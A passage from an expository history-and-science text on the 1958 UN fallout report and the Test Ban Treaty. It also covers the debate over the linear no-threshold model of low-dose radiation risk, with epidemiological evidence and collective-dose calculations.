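Each year of testing could therefore cause no leukaemia cases or several thousand, and no measurement then available could show which. The group wrote that its figures were not the expected result, "not even the likely one", but that it could not rule them out with present knowledge. It also left carbon-14 out of the totals. Carbon-14 from tests up to 1958 would eventually deliver 0.4 to 0.8 millisieverts, more than the 0.27 that the reproductive organs would receive from all other worldwide fallout, but over some 8,000 years.

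### Lodge's telegrams

Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, criticized Washington's public statements on fallout before the report was finished. In the State Department's *Telegram 1259 From USUN*, filed on 2 May 1958, he argued that Washington's habit of playing down the danger had let the Soviet Union cast the United States as an apologist for fallout, and that calling the danger "negligible" had become counter-productive. He wanted official statements that explained the genetic and other effects to laymen, regular publication of fallout data from around the world, and full support for the committee and its scientific conclusions.

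Lodge had tactical reasons for this candour. He thought facts would calm what he considered irrational fear. He also thought the United States might one day oppose testing while the Soviet Union continued, and that a record of honesty about fallout would then strengthen the American position.

He was gloomier in the State Department's *Telegram 1310 From USUN*, filed on 14 May. He expected the report to strengthen opposition to testing even though it showed that tests posed only a fraction of the hazard that medical and natural sources did. Few of the facts were new, and many came from the US National Academy of Sciences. But the academy had considered them alongside the needs of Western security, which the committee did not do, and the UN's name would bring them worldwide attention.

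Lodge listed the passages he feared most. One was the finding that rice eaters might get five times the marrow dose of milk drinkers, which he glossed as Asians compared with Americans and the British. Another was the possible effect on intelligence and length of life. The draft also contained estimates for each year of continued testing, on the most unfavourable assumptions:

- 2,000 to 30,000 cases of leukaemia
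- 6,000 to 170,000 bone tumours
- 1,000 to 120,000 major genetic defects

He doubted that pointing to the uncertainty would help, since critics would reply that any error should be on the safe side. He advised that if Washington was moving towards suspending tests, it should announce this before the report came out.

Lodge's telegrams are good evidence of the report's political weight because he wrote them in confidence and had no reason to flatter the committee. But they record what he expected, and his government had other reasons to consider a halt to testing.

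### The fight over paragraph 54

The committee's members agreed on the science but split over its implications, which they had to state in paragraph 54 of the report's last chapter. The Soviet delegation wanted the committee to call for an immediate end to nuclear tests. India proposed saying that tests were then the main source of the rise in worldwide contamination. The N.Z. Press Association's *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health* listed the votes on both proposals.

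| Draft | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet | Czechoslovakia, Soviet Union, United Arab Republic | Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Mexico, Sweden, United States | Belgium, India |
| Indian | Brazil, France, India, Japan, United States | Argentina, Australia, Britain, Mexico, Sweden | Belgium, Canada, Czechoslovakia, Soviet Union, United Arab Republic |

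The vote on the Indian text did not follow the alliances. The United States supported a sentence that blamed nuclear tests, Britain opposed it, and the Soviet Union abstained. The vote was tied, so a Soviet vote in favour would have carried the text. Perhaps the Americans supported it because it was a statement of fact that did not commit them to anything, and the Soviet delegation abstained because it did not want a weaker substitute for its own demand.

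The majority instead adopted wording that closely matched a Belgian draft. Lodge reported that his department considered this draft the best it could get. The majority stated that all steps to reduce people's exposure would benefit health, such as avoiding unnecessary exposure from medical, industrial and other peaceful uses, and "the cessation of contamination of the environment by explosions of nuclear weapons". They added that controlling these sources involved national and international decisions outside the committee's work.

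Both sides got something from this. The Soviet Union had a UN text that linked an end to fallout with better health, while the United States had a text that mentioned X-rays in the same sentence and did not demand an end to testing. The word "contamination" also left room for tests that released no fallout. Lodge noted that Washington could say it was developing bombs that would not contaminate the environment, though earlier in May he had complained that carbon-14 gave the Soviets a "propaganda answer to clean bomb". He doubted that such distinctions would impress the public, and the New Zealand headline in August, "Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health", left them out.

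### Four readings of the same numbers

By the time the UN General Assembly's First Committee debated the report on 5 December 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing and were negotiating in Geneva. The Assembly's record shows that delegates used the report to support quite different positions.

Valerian Zorin, arguing for a permanent halt, cited 3,750,000 cases, or 125,000 a year over a thirty-year generation. The draft Lodge had seen gave ranges that run from 9,000 to 320,000 a year for the three diseases together, so Zorin's number was possible, but he gave no lower figure. He also told the delegates that the committee had found it imperative to halt contamination by nuclear explosions, which is stronger than the wording of paragraph 54. He used the findings on diet and geography against the United States, claiming that it tested in spring and summer because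 the winds then carried fallout towards Asia.

The American delegate, Barco, stressed the uncertainty and said that doctors might use X-rays more carefully and that safety experts would have better information for their regulations. He did not discuss the estimated cases. South Africa's delegate went further, noting that much of the existing hazard came from civil, medical and industrial uses. He wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency to take the lead on those.

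Arthur Lall of India thought the estimates, though approximate, were among the most important parts of the report because no international document had contained such figures before. He also pointed to a weakness in the data that affected India. Strontium fell most heavily between 10 and 50 degrees north, where much of the world's population lives, but countries there had reported conflicting measurements. He wanted the committee to keep working for at least as long as testing continued.

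Rolf Sievert, representing Sweden, argued that the science was already changing. New experiments had cast doubt on the assumption that mutations stay proportional to dose when the dose is very small and spread over a long time. If leukaemia also began with mutations, he said, the long-term danger from caesium and strontium might prove negligible. But other new findings suggested greater danger. Some fallout came down as intensely radioactive particles that could kill the cells they touched within hours, and Swedish instruments had recently recorded radioactivity in the upper air at five times the previous maximum. Sievert was the only one of the four whose interpretation did not clearly support a position on testing.

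### The largest tests, and a second report

The pause lasted almost three years for the three powers in Geneva, though France began testing in the Sahara in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed atmospheric tests on 1 September 1961. On 27 October the General Assembly appealed to it not to explode a bomb of about 50 megatons, but three days later it did so over Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic. The bomb was the largest ever exploded. The United States returned to atmospheric testing in April 1962. Tests in 1961 and 1962 accounted for more than half the explosive power of all atmospheric tests.

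The leaders who ordered these tests knew about fallout. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the 50-megaton bomb, had published an estimate of the deaths from carbon-14 in 1958. In 1961 he urged Nikita Khrushchev not to resume testing, and Khrushchev told him to leave politics to the politicians. The Soviet government was then in a confrontation with the West over Berlin and was behind in the nuclear arms race. Its delegate Semyon Tsarapkin told the UN's First Committee that international tension made it impossible to solve the problem of tests separately from general disarmament. Because of fallout, however, Soviet engineers replaced uranium in the design with lead, which halved the bomb's power and greatly reduced the fission debris.

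The committee's second full report came out in August 1962, while the United States and the Soviet Union were both testing. It adopted dose commitment as a standard way to describe fallout. It relied more on comparisons with natural radiation than on totals of future cases, which avoided some of the guesswork behind the 1958 figures. It was also more direct about testing than paragraph 54 had been. The committee said that no effective measures could prevent the harm from worldwide contamination, and that a final end to nuclear tests would therefore benefit present and future generations. The Soviet Union had wanted a statement of this kind in 1958, but by 1962 the statement applied to Soviet tests as much as to American ones.

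### What the reports contributed to the treaty

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 25 July 1963 and signed it on 5 August. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes it as the first important East-West arms control treaty of the Cold War.

The reports' clearest contribution was an agreed set of facts. In 1957 delegates could still choose whichever estimate they liked. In a debate recorded by the United Nations, one delegate quoted British scientists who thought that tests had put 50,000 people in serious danger of bone cancer, and the chemist Linus Pauling, who blamed tests for a 1 per cent rise in the number of disabled children. In *The Biological Hazards of Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1957), the Federation of American Scientists tried to reconcile views that still diverged after several detailed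 reports and two weeks of congressional hearings. After 1958 governments had one set of ranges that scientists from both alliances had accepted.

Much of the science was older, however. In June 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences and Britain's Medical Research Council had published reviews with nearly identical conclusions. The academy did not consider strontium-90 a current threat but warned that it could become one if contamination increased substantially. UNSCEAR added international agreement, including Soviet and Indian signatures. The US Federal Radiation Council, which advised the president on radiation, soon cited the 1958 report in its own first report, which EPA (2015) republished. The lawyers of the Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee also drew on the 1958 report in a study of whether nuclear tests were legal, and concluded in 1964 that tests above ground were an international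 wrong. Ceylon's delegation had cautioned that lawyers depended on scientists for the facts and had not heard the other side.

Public pressure against testing grew out of the Bravo test of 1954 and the death of Kuboyama, well before the committee published anything. By January 1958 Pauling had collected the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists against testing. In *Effects of Radiation and Fallout*, a pamphlet for ordinary readers, the geneticist Crow (1957) wrote that the atomic age had brought "great hopes and even greater fears". In November 1961 women in dozens of American cities went on strike for a day to protest against the arms race, and many of them worried about strontium in their children's milk. The committee gave such people a source that neither superpower could easily dismiss as propaganda, as Lodge had feared. But they would have had reason to protest without it, and the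 renewed testing of 1961 did more to mobilize them than any report.

Governments' own decisions depended mostly on whether they could detect cheating. In the summer of 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva to study how to detect secret explosions. They finished on 21 August, and the next day President Eisenhower offered to suspend tests and negotiate. UNSCEAR's report had come out twelve days before his offer and may have added to the pressure, but he had been waiting for the agreement on detection. Jacobson and Stein follow the talks through two more technical working groups, a panel on seismic research and long arguments over a control organization. The talks were still deadlocked in 1962. A speaker in a debate recorded by the United Nations recalled that the Soviet Union thought international control unnecessary because modern instruments could identify almost any explosion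 from far away. The Western powers wanted inspections because they did not trust instruments to tell a small underground test from an earthquake.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought Kennedy and Khrushchev close to nuclear war, and both then looked for an agreement that could reduce the danger. They also worried about new nuclear powers, especially China. On 6 November, nine days after the crisis eased, the General Assembly passed a resolution on nuclear tests by 75 votes to none, with 21 abstentions. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the United States and Britain voted against a paragraph asking for all tests to end by 1 January 1963. The Soviet bloc voted against another, which proposed that, if no wider agreement had been reached by that date, tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water should be banned immediately and underground tests temporarily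 halted and monitored. Nine months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in those three environments but not underground.

This compromise makes the causes hard to separate, because atmospheric tests spread the most fallout and were also the easiest to detect without inspectors. A government that cared only about health could have chosen the same limits as one that cared only about verification.

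The text of the treaty shows that fallout was a concern. Its preamble states a wish to end "the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances", which is close to the language of paragraph 54. The treaty also forbids an underground explosion if debris spreads beyond the borders of the testing state, a rule that makes little sense except as a protection against fallout. When Kennedy presented the treaty to Americans on television, he conceded that the number of children with leukaemia or bone cancer from fallout might seem small beside natural hazards, but said that even one death or one malformed baby should concern everyone. That argument depends on the idea that small doses can do harm, which the committee had endorsed in 1958.

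Historians of the fallout debate give it more weight than a history of the negotiations alone would suggest, but they do not treat the committee as its main actor. In *Blowing on the Wind* (1978), Robert Divine follows the American debate from 1954 to 1960 and links the 1958 suspension of testing to public anxiety and world opinion. Toshihiro Higuchi argues in *Political Fallout* (2020) that the test ban began as an arms control measure and also became a way to limit radioactive pollution. Higuchi's account allows the committee a larger role, because governments had to accept fallout as a worldwide hazard before they could write a treaty against it.

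UNSCEAR's claim that its reports provided "scientific grounds" for the treaty is fair if the phrase means an agreed description of the hazard, but too strong if it means that the reports brought the governments to an agreement. Those governments already had the first report when they carried out the tests of 1961 and 1962. The treaty ended most fallout from tests by the three powers that negotiated it, but they continued to test underground for decades, and France and China did not sign.

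## The linear no-threshold model and the dispute over low doses

In 1958 the committee's experts could not say whether fallout would cause thousands of cases of leukaemia or none, because they did not know whether small doses did any harm. Nobody has fully settled the question since. Most radiation bodies work with the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which is a single formula:

excess risk = coefficient × dose

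Under the linear no-threshold model, half the dose carries half the risk, and only a dose of zero carries none. Researchers estimate the risk per unit of dose mainly from people who received moderate or large doses. They apply the same rate to the doses people get from fallout, a chest X-ray or living near a reactor, where they can rarely measure any effect.

### Five curves through the same points

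Specialists often express the excess as a fraction of the normal cancer rate, called the excess relative risk. A value of 50 per cent means 50 per cent more cancers than usual. The table compares LNT with its four main alternatives. The coefficients are illustrative, chosen so that every curve gives 50 per cent at 1 gray.

| Curve | Excess relative risk at dose d, in grays | 2 Gy | 1 Gy | 0.1 Gy | 0.01 Gy |
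|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear no-threshold | 0.5d | 100% | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Threshold at 0.05 Gy | zero up to 0.05, then 0.526 × (d − 0.05) | 103% | 50% | 2.6% | 0 |
| Linear-quadratic | 0.4d + 0.1d² | 120% | 50% | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| Supralinear | 0.5 × d^0.8 | 87% | 50% | 7.9% | 1.3% |
| Hormetic | 0.5d − d × e^(−20d) | 100% | 50% | 3.6% | −0.3% |

Each curve reflects an assumption about biology. If cells repair all damage up to some dose, the curve has a threshold. If some harm requires two separate hits on the same cell, risk rises partly with the square of the dose, and a small dose does less harm per gray than a large one. On a supralinear curve, the first small dose does the most harm per gray. Hormesis means that a little radiation protects people, for example by stimulating repair, so the excess risk falls below zero.

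At 2 grays, all five curves lie within a fifth of the straight line. The best long-term study of people, which follows the atomic bomb survivors, is no more precise. CNSC's *INWORKS*, a page by Canada's nuclear regulator, gives the study's 2022 estimate as 0.44 per gray, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.54. At 0.01 gray, the supralinear curve gives two and a half times the risk of the straight line, but the hormetic curve gives a benefit. Researchers therefore need data from low doses to choose between the curves.

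### Why low doses resist direct study

The extra cancer deaths from a low dose are hard to count because they are few compared with the deaths expected anyway. In *Conclusions du rapport de l'UNSCEAR*, Richardson (2026), the epidemiologist who led the group that wrote the committee's new cancer review, considers 10,000 people of all ages in a population like that of Europe or North America. Without the radiation, about 1,700 of them would die of a solid cancer (any cancer except those of the blood and lymph) before the age of 100. A single dose of 0.1 gray would add about 70 deaths.

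Suppose N people receive a dose d, a share b would die of solid cancer anyway, and each gray adds a share k. The extra deaths number N × k × d. The ordinary deaths vary by chance, typically by about the square root of N × b. If the extra deaths must be at least twice this variation to stand out, then:

N ≥ 4b ÷ (k × d)²

The dose is squared in the denominator, so a tenth of the dose requires a hundred times as many people. Richardson's figures give b = 0.17 and k = 0.07 per gray.

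| Dose | Extra deaths per 10,000 people | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gy | 700 | 140 |
| 0.1 Gy | 70 | 14,000 |
| 0.01 Gy | 7 | 1.4 million |
| 0.001 Gy | 0.7 | 140 million |

These are minimums, because they apply only if researchers know the ordinary death rate exactly and follow everyone until death. Comparing the exposed people with an unexposed group of the same size doubles the number needed in each group.

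At 0.01 gray, the extra deaths are 0.4 per cent of the ordinary ones. A slight difference in smoking between the exposed and comparison groups could therefore hide the effect or create a false one, however many people took part.

Rare cancers are easier to study because fewer ordinary cases obscure the extra ones. Among 10,000 one-year-olds who received 0.02 gray to the bone marrow, Richardson expects about 6 extra cases of leukaemia and related disorders by the age of 30, on top of 9 ordinary ones. By the same formula, 10,000 children would be enough to show this effect, whereas a study of solid cancers at that dose would need about 350,000 people.

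Studies of children who had CT scans have therefore become important. The European EPI-CT study followed almost a million of them and found significantly more blood cancers in the group that received 10 to 15 milligrays. Such studies have their own weakness, because the illness that leads a doctor to order a scan may itself raise the risk of cancer. An Oxford group led by Angela McLean noted confounding factors in earlier scan studies, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxford review*.

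### The survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki

The Life Span Study, which began in 1950, is still the main source of risk estimates. It includes more than 80,000 atomic bomb survivors whose doses researchers could estimate from each person's location and shielding. About four-fifths received less than 0.1 gray, but some received several grays. The study also covers both sexes and all ages, unlike most studies of patients or workers.

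UNSCEAR (1994) used deaths among atomic bomb survivors up to 1987 to estimate that 1 sievert received all at once would eventually cause fatal solid tumours in 11 per cent of people and fatal leukaemia in 1 per cent. Most survivors were still alive, so the committee had to assume how their risk would change with age. Other assumptions about this change lowered the figure for solid tumours by 20 to 40 per cent. For doses below 0.2 sievert, the committee divided the total by two because it judged that small doses probably did less harm per sievert. This gave 4 to 6 per cent per sievert, and the committee kept its earlier round figure of 5. At that rate, a CT scan of 10 millisieverts carries about a one in 2,000 risk of fatal cancer.

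The committee therefore used a straight line at low doses, but with half the slope of a line drawn from the high doses to zero, which is close to what a linear-quadratic curve would give.

The shape of the dose-response curve is still uncertain even among the survivors. The models in the committee's new review multiply a function of dose by adjustments for sex, age at exposure and current age. That function is linear-quadratic for leukaemia, but for new cases of solid cancer it is linear-quadratic in men and linear in women. There is no obvious biological reason for the curve to bend only in men, so the shape of any single fit deserves some caution.

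The survivors are also an unusual group. They received their main dose in an instant, while most people receive theirs over years. The study began five years after the bombs, so it left out those who had already died, and conscription had earlier taken healthy adults out of the cities. An analysis of deaths up to 2003 found a significant association with dose only when it included doses up to about 150 milligrays. Later work on new cases of cancer found a significant association below 100 milligrays.

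### Workers who wore badges

Nuclear workers are more like the people whom radiation rules protect. They receive small doses over many years and wear badges that record them. INWORKS, the International Nuclear Workers Study, combines records from France, Britain and the United States. In *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers*, Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues (2023) followed 309,932 workers for an average of 35 years. Of these, 103,553 had died, 28,089 from solid cancers. Among workers with any recorded dose, the average cumulative dose to the colon, used as a proxy for the whole-body dose, was about 21 milligrays.

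The study compared workers of the same country, sex, age, birth period and social position, and ignored doses from the last ten years because cancer takes time to develop. Deaths from solid cancer rose by 52 per cent per gray, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 27 to 77 per cent. At the average dose, the increase was about 1 per cent. The study also repeated the analysis using only lower doses.

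| Cumulative doses included | Excess relative rate per gray | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.77 |
| Up to 200 mGy | 0.97 | 0.55 to 1.39 |
| Up to 100 mGy | 1.12 | 0.45 to 1.80 |
| Up to 50 mGy | 1.38 | 0.20 to 2.60 |
| Up to 20 mGy | 1.30 | −1.33 to 4.06 |

The excess risk is visible below 50 milligrays, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold much above that dose. Below 20 milligrays, the uncertainty interval is so wide that it is consistent with a threshold, a straight line, or a risk much higher than a straight line predicts.

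Richardson and colleagues had no smoking records for individual workers, so they checked indirectly whether smoking had influenced the results. Excluding lung cancer barely changed the estimate, to 0.46. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which smoking causes and low doses of radiation are not known to cause, showed little association with dose. If the workers with higher doses had also smoked much more, excluding lung cancer would probably have changed the estimate more, and COPD would probably have been more strongly associated with dose.

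The same check gave a less reassuring result in the United States. The Million Person Study covers about thirty groups of American workers and veterans, and its researchers have published more than a hundred articles over two decades, according to *The U.S. Million Person Study of Low-Dose-Rate Health Effects* by ORISE, a US Department of Energy institute that helps run the study. One of its newest parts, *Mortality among U.S. Industrial Radiographers Exposed to Ionizing Radiation, 1969-2019* (2026), followed 123,401 people who used gamma sources to inspect things such as welds. Their average marrow dose was 15 milligrays.

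Leukaemia, excluding one chronic type, rose by 45 per cent per 100 milligrays, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 85 per cent. Solid cancers rose by 6 per cent per 100 milligrays, close to the INWORKS figure, but smoking may partly explain that rise. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease also rose with dose, by 19 per cent, and excluding lung cancer and mesothelioma (a tumour caused by asbestos) reduced the rise in solid cancers to 2 per cent, which was no longer statistically significant. The leukaemia result is therefore much stronger evidence than the solid cancer result.

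The Million Person Study has not yet produced a pooled estimate. Ian Fairlie, a critic of official risk estimates, summarizes early findings from some 600,000 people in *US Million Person Study on low dose rate exposures to radiation* (nuclear-news, September 2026). He lists a risk of leukaemia, some evidence of an increase in solid cancers, a low risk of lung cancer and an association with Parkinson's disease. He thinks the findings fit with INWORKS, but nobody can check how closely without a common risk estimate per gray.

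### Cells, animals and four reports

Biologists can also study low doses in the laboratory, where they can see damage in a cell long before an epidemiologist could count a tumour. A particle or ray leaves a track of ionizations through the cells it crosses. At very low doses most cells are not hit and few are hit twice, so halving the dose halves the number of damaged cells without changing the damage in each. If one badly repaired cell can start a cancer, the risk should fall in proportion to the dose, down to zero.

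But cells also respond to damage. In experiments on the adaptive response, biologists give cells a small dose and later a larger one. The first dose often reduces the number of broken chromosomes and mutations that the second causes, probably because the cells have stepped up their repair. If this also happened in people and prevented cancer, LNT would exaggerate the danger of low doses.

The committee took up this possibility in 1994. It accepted that evidence of the response was substantial but noted that the response did not occur in every type of cell. Extensive animal data and limited human data showed no sign that the response reduced cancer. UNSCEAR called it "premature" to draw conclusions for radiation protection and asked for more experiments.

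The committee's 2000 report gave a more definite reason for doubting a threshold. A single radiation track can break both strands of the DNA or cause several kinds of damage close together, and cells often repair this clustered damage wrongly. The committee saw no good reason to assume a threshold for tumours in general, though it said the mechanisms were still uncertain.

By 2006, laboratory findings also gave reason to suspect that low doses might be more harmful than the model implied. Experimenters had found damage in cells next to those that radiation had hit (the bystander effect) and damage that appeared many cell generations later (genomic instability). The committee reviewed both effects and concluded that the data did not require it to change its risk coefficients.

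The committee went furthest in its 2020/2021 report, whose third annex examines what biology can contribute to estimates of cancer risk at low doses. Bouffler, Candéias and colleagues (2022) summarize the expert group's work in *UNSCEAR 2020/2021 Report on Biological mechanisms*. By then the committee defined a low dose as 100 milligrays or less, and a low dose rate as 0.1 milligrays a minute or less. The group judged each study for quality and relevance, and considered topics ranging from DNA repair to the immune system.

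The group found that low doses had lengthened life in some animal experiments and may have reduced tumours, though nobody understood the reasons well enough. But other work suggested that low doses could stimulate the growth of blood vessels that feed tumours. The roles of the bystander effect, genomic instability and the adaptive response in cancer remained unclear. The committee nevertheless found "good justification" for a model without a threshold, because mutations and chromosome damage have a well-established role in cancer. From the mechanisms, it judged that there was no threshold down to at least 10 milligrays.

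Over 27 years the committee kept the same basic position but gave more detailed reasons for it. It also continued to include uncertain findings, which makes its reports useful to people who disagree with its conclusions.

The committee's 2025 cancer review reported stronger evidence from people exposed to less than 0.1 gray for most of the cancers it considered. This finding calls for some caution because five of the INWORKS paper's twelve authors, including Richardson, also worked on the review as writers or critical reviewers. They know the data better than almost anyone, but they were partly assessing their own study.

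### The case that LNT overstates the risk

France's academies of sciences and of medicine made the best-known case for this view in a joint 2005 report. They accepted LNT as a convenient tool for regulation but doubted its use for estimating cancers from doses below 100 millisieverts, and especially below 10. They argued that a cell's defences change with dose. A slightly damaged cell may repair itself accurately or die, and a dead cell cannot become a tumour. Ordinary chemistry in the body also damages DNA constantly, and cells cope with this, so a little more damage from radiation might make no difference.

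The reply is that radiation and ordinary chemistry damage DNA in different patterns. Ordinary chemistry scatters single faults along the DNA, while a radiation track can leave several close together, where repair is most likely to go wrong. Even occasional failures of repair would leave some risk. The excess that INWORKS found below 50 milligrays and the childhood leukaemia in the scan studies also count against a general threshold near 100 milligrays. They provide little evidence about doses below 10 milligrays, where the academies could still be right.

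Supporters of hormesis go further and expect low doses to be beneficial. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* notes that in several studies people in areas of high natural radiation had less cancer, but that many of those areas are at high altitude, where the air is cleaner. It also reports that people living around the Japanese spa of Misasa, known for its radon, had less lung cancer than the national average. Six years later, researchers compared Misasa residents whose homes had high and low radon levels and found no difference in cancer deaths. The second comparison was the better test because the neighbours were more alike in other ways. The animal results are harder to dismiss, but without a known mechanism it is difficult to say whether they apply to people.

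Another objection is that radiation does less harm when the dose is spread over time. In Works in Progress' *How to lie about radiation* (2026), Alex Chalmers and Ben Southwood compare radiation to beer: drinking a bottle a night for a year is much less harmful than drinking 365 bottles at once. Cells have more time to repair slow damage, and the committee allowed for this by dividing its high-dose estimate by two. The question is whether the true factor is larger.

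Studies of workers conflict on whether slow exposure is safer than sudden exposure. At Mayak, the Soviet plutonium works in the Urals, the risk per gray was a third to a quarter of the INWORKS figure, although doses from the early years are very uncertain. INWORKS found no sign of a reduction. Its estimate of 0.52 per gray is higher than the 0.32 per sievert for male bomb survivors exposed between the ages of 20 and 60, though the intervals overlap. If slow exposure were many times safer, INWORKS should have found a much smaller effect.

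The LNT model is testable, as a scientific model has to be, though some critics also call it unscientific because nobody has proved that the smallest doses cause cancer. A large enough study that found no excess cancers at a dose where LNT implies a clear excess would count against the model. The lack of proof at 1 milligray is a reason to be cautious about the model's estimate there, and equally about an estimate of zero.

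### The case that LNT understates the risk

The INWORKS table gives some support to the opposite view. The slope for doses up to 100 milligrays is twice the slope for all doses, as a supralinear curve would predict. But the two intervals overlap, and there are other explanations. Workers hired before 1958 wore cruder badges, and their estimated slope was only 0.20 per gray, compared with 1.22 for those hired later. When Richardson and colleagues left out workers flagged for internal contamination or monitoring, the curve was close to straight. The flattening at high doses may therefore come from the records rather than biology. Even so, the results give little support for halving the risk at low doses, and whether to halve it matters more for everyday estimates than the exact shape of the curve.

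The bystander effect, in which each hit could harm more than one cell, could lead the model to underestimate the risk only at doses smaller than those in the studies. The effect would also have occurred in the bomb survivors and the nuclear workers, so the coefficient already includes any cancers it caused among them.

The hardest objection concerns internal emitters, radioactive substances that people breathe in or swallow. Absorbed dose is an average over an organ, but a speck of plutonium in the lung can give a very large dose to the few cells around it and almost none to the rest, so the average may understate the danger. The survivors' main dose came from outside the body, so critics doubt that the survivor data are a good guide to the risk from plutonium in the lung or strontium-90 in bone. They also argue that fallout contaminated some of the study's comparison group, which would hide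 part of the effect.

The European Committee on Radiation Risk (ECRR), a private group of critics, takes this argument furthest in *Assessing Radiation Risk* (2026). It says current limits are wrong by a factor of up to 1,000 and blames this error for more than five million cancer deaths since 1950.

Besides studying the bomb survivors, researchers have estimated the risks of internal emitters from patients who received radium-224, for bone cancer, and patients injected with Thorotrast, an X-ray dye containing thorium, for liver cancer. The radiation factor of 20 for alpha particles already allows for the greater damage they do to tissue. UNSCEAR reported in 1994 that workers with small amounts of plutonium in their bodies had no excess cancer, while Russian workers with more plutonium and high external doses had extra lung cancers. If the risk estimates were a thousand times too low, even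 the small exposures would probably have produced a visible excess.

Iodine-131 provides a direct test, which partly supports the critics. In 1994 the committee thought that iodine inside the thyroid was perhaps three to five times less effective at causing cancer than external radiation. In the new review, a risk model based on the bomb survivors agrees with one from a Ukrainian-American study of people exposed after Chernobyl, mostly to iodine. Among 10,000 girls who received 0.1 gray to the thyroid at the age of one, Richardson expects about 19 thyroid cancers by the age of 30 in addition to 16 ordinary cases. The 1994 estimate therefore understated the risk of iodine-131 to young children, but only by a factor of a few.

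Critics also point to clusters of childhood leukaemia near British nuclear sites. UNSCEAR considered it unlikely that radiation had caused them and suggested that an infection might have spread when urban and rural people mixed. It also noted that studies in Canada, France, Germany and the United States had found no such pattern. But a later German study, published in 2008, found about twice the usual rate of leukaemia among children under five living within five kilometres of nuclear power stations. The estimated doses were far too small to explain this under any standard model. Critics take this gap as evidence that the models are wrong, while most specialists suspect another, as yet unidentified, cause.

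### A description and a rule

The linear no-threshold (LNT) model can be used as a description of what radiation does in the body or as a rule for limiting exposure. The evidence supports the description fairly well down to some tens of milligrays, and somewhat lower for childhood leukaemia. Below those doses, the description is an inference from biology. The rule requires less evidence, because an authority can reasonably treat a dose as risky before anyone has proved that it is.

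The bodies that use the LNT model have usually acknowledged that it is an assumption. ICRP reviewed the case for a universal threshold in 2005 and kept the model. Two years later it wrote that the model was "not universally accepted as biological truth" and called it a prudent judgement for public policy. The US National Academies' *Leveraging Advances in Modern Science to Revitalize Low-Dose Radiation Research* (2022) likewise describes it as the standard model of regulators, who rely on assumptions where clear evidence is lacking.

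The rule also makes regulation simpler. If every milligray carries the same risk, a regulator can limit one source without knowing about the others and can add up a worker's doses over a career. With a threshold, the danger from a reactor's emissions might depend on how many CT scans each person living nearby had already had.

Prudence can be expensive, however. Because no dose counts as safe, regulators require operators to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed dropping this requirement, as Pappas (2026) reports in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*. A safety rule can be good even if it errs on the side of caution, but an estimate of how many people will die needs to be accurate. Anyone who makes such an estimate by multiplying tiny doses by large populations is assuming that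 LNT correctly describes the risk at the doses where the evidence for it is weakest.

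## Collective dose, and the difference between attributing harm and projecting it

To estimate how many people a source of radiation will harm, specialists usually start from its collective dose, the sum of the doses that everyone in a population receives. The unit is the person-sievert. Suppose a million people each receive 1 millisievert, about as much as they get from natural sources in five months. Their collective dose is 1,000 person-sieverts. At the committee's round figure of 5 per cent per sievert, the calculation is:

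1,000 person-sieverts × 0.05 deaths per person-sievert = 50 deaths from cancer

In a rich country roughly one person in five dies of cancer, so some 200,000 of the million would die of it anyway.

If LNT holds, the number of projected deaths depends only on the collective dose. Ten million people who receive 0.1 millisieverts each also have a collective dose of 1,000 person-sieverts, which gives 50 projected deaths. A higher chimney lowers the dose to a plant's neighbours, but this does not help if more people breathe the diluted gas. Jack Valentin calls this the tall smoke stack problem in *The Legacy of Bo Lindell*.

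### Doses that arrive over decades

Fallout exposes people to radiation for decades, so the dose in any one year is a poor guide to the harm. The committee therefore adopted the dose commitment in its 1962 report. This is the average dose per person that a test or a year of discharges will eventually deliver. Valentin (1995), in *Truth Or Consequences*, credits the concept to Bo Lindell, a Swedish physicist who worked for the committee as a scientific secretary. Lindell said in a 2012 interview for ICRP's oral history project that he had wanted to know which quantities scientists needed to estimate the risk to people, and that the answer was always a dose commitment. He had worked on the problem in long discussions with Dan Beninson, an Argentine colleague.

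The dose commitment from one year of a practice also equals the annual dose people will eventually receive if the practice continues unchanged. For example, one year's discharges from a plant might give each person 10 microsieverts that year, 9 the next, then 8.1, falling by a tenth each year, for a total of 100 microsieverts. If the plant discharges the same amount every year, each person will eventually receive 10 microsieverts from the current year's discharge, 9 from the previous year's, 8.1 from the one before, and so on, which adds up to nearly 100 microsieverts a year. A regulator who looked only at the first year's dose would underestimate the eventual annual dose tenfold.

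Multiplying the dose commitment by the number of people gives a collective dose that includes people not yet born. For carbon-14, most of them will live thousands of years from now. Lindell did not think science could determine whether they should count. He regarded indifference to future generations as a different ethical view rather than a mistake. There is also a practical limit, because nobody knows how many people will be alive then or how they will live. For this reason, the IAEA's *Attribution of Radiation Health Effects and Inference of Radiation Risks* (2023) concludes that collective dose is not a reliable guide to the risks from a waste repository after it closes.

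A total can also hide a bad outcome for a few people. Lindell thought ICRP was unusual because it tried to limit both the risk to each individual and the total harm from a practice, while most fields limited only one of these.

### Why no study could find the fifty

Even with no radiation, the number of cancer deaths in a million people would vary by chance, typically by about the square root of 200,000, or 450. The 50 projected deaths are a ninth of that. If researchers compared the exposed million with an identical million who had received no extra dose, the exposed group would have about a 47 per cent chance of showing fewer cancer deaths, even if radiation had killed 50 of its members.

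At a risk of 5 per cent per sievert, the increase would be distinguishable from chance only in a group of about 320 million exposed people, and even then a slight difference in smoking could hide it.

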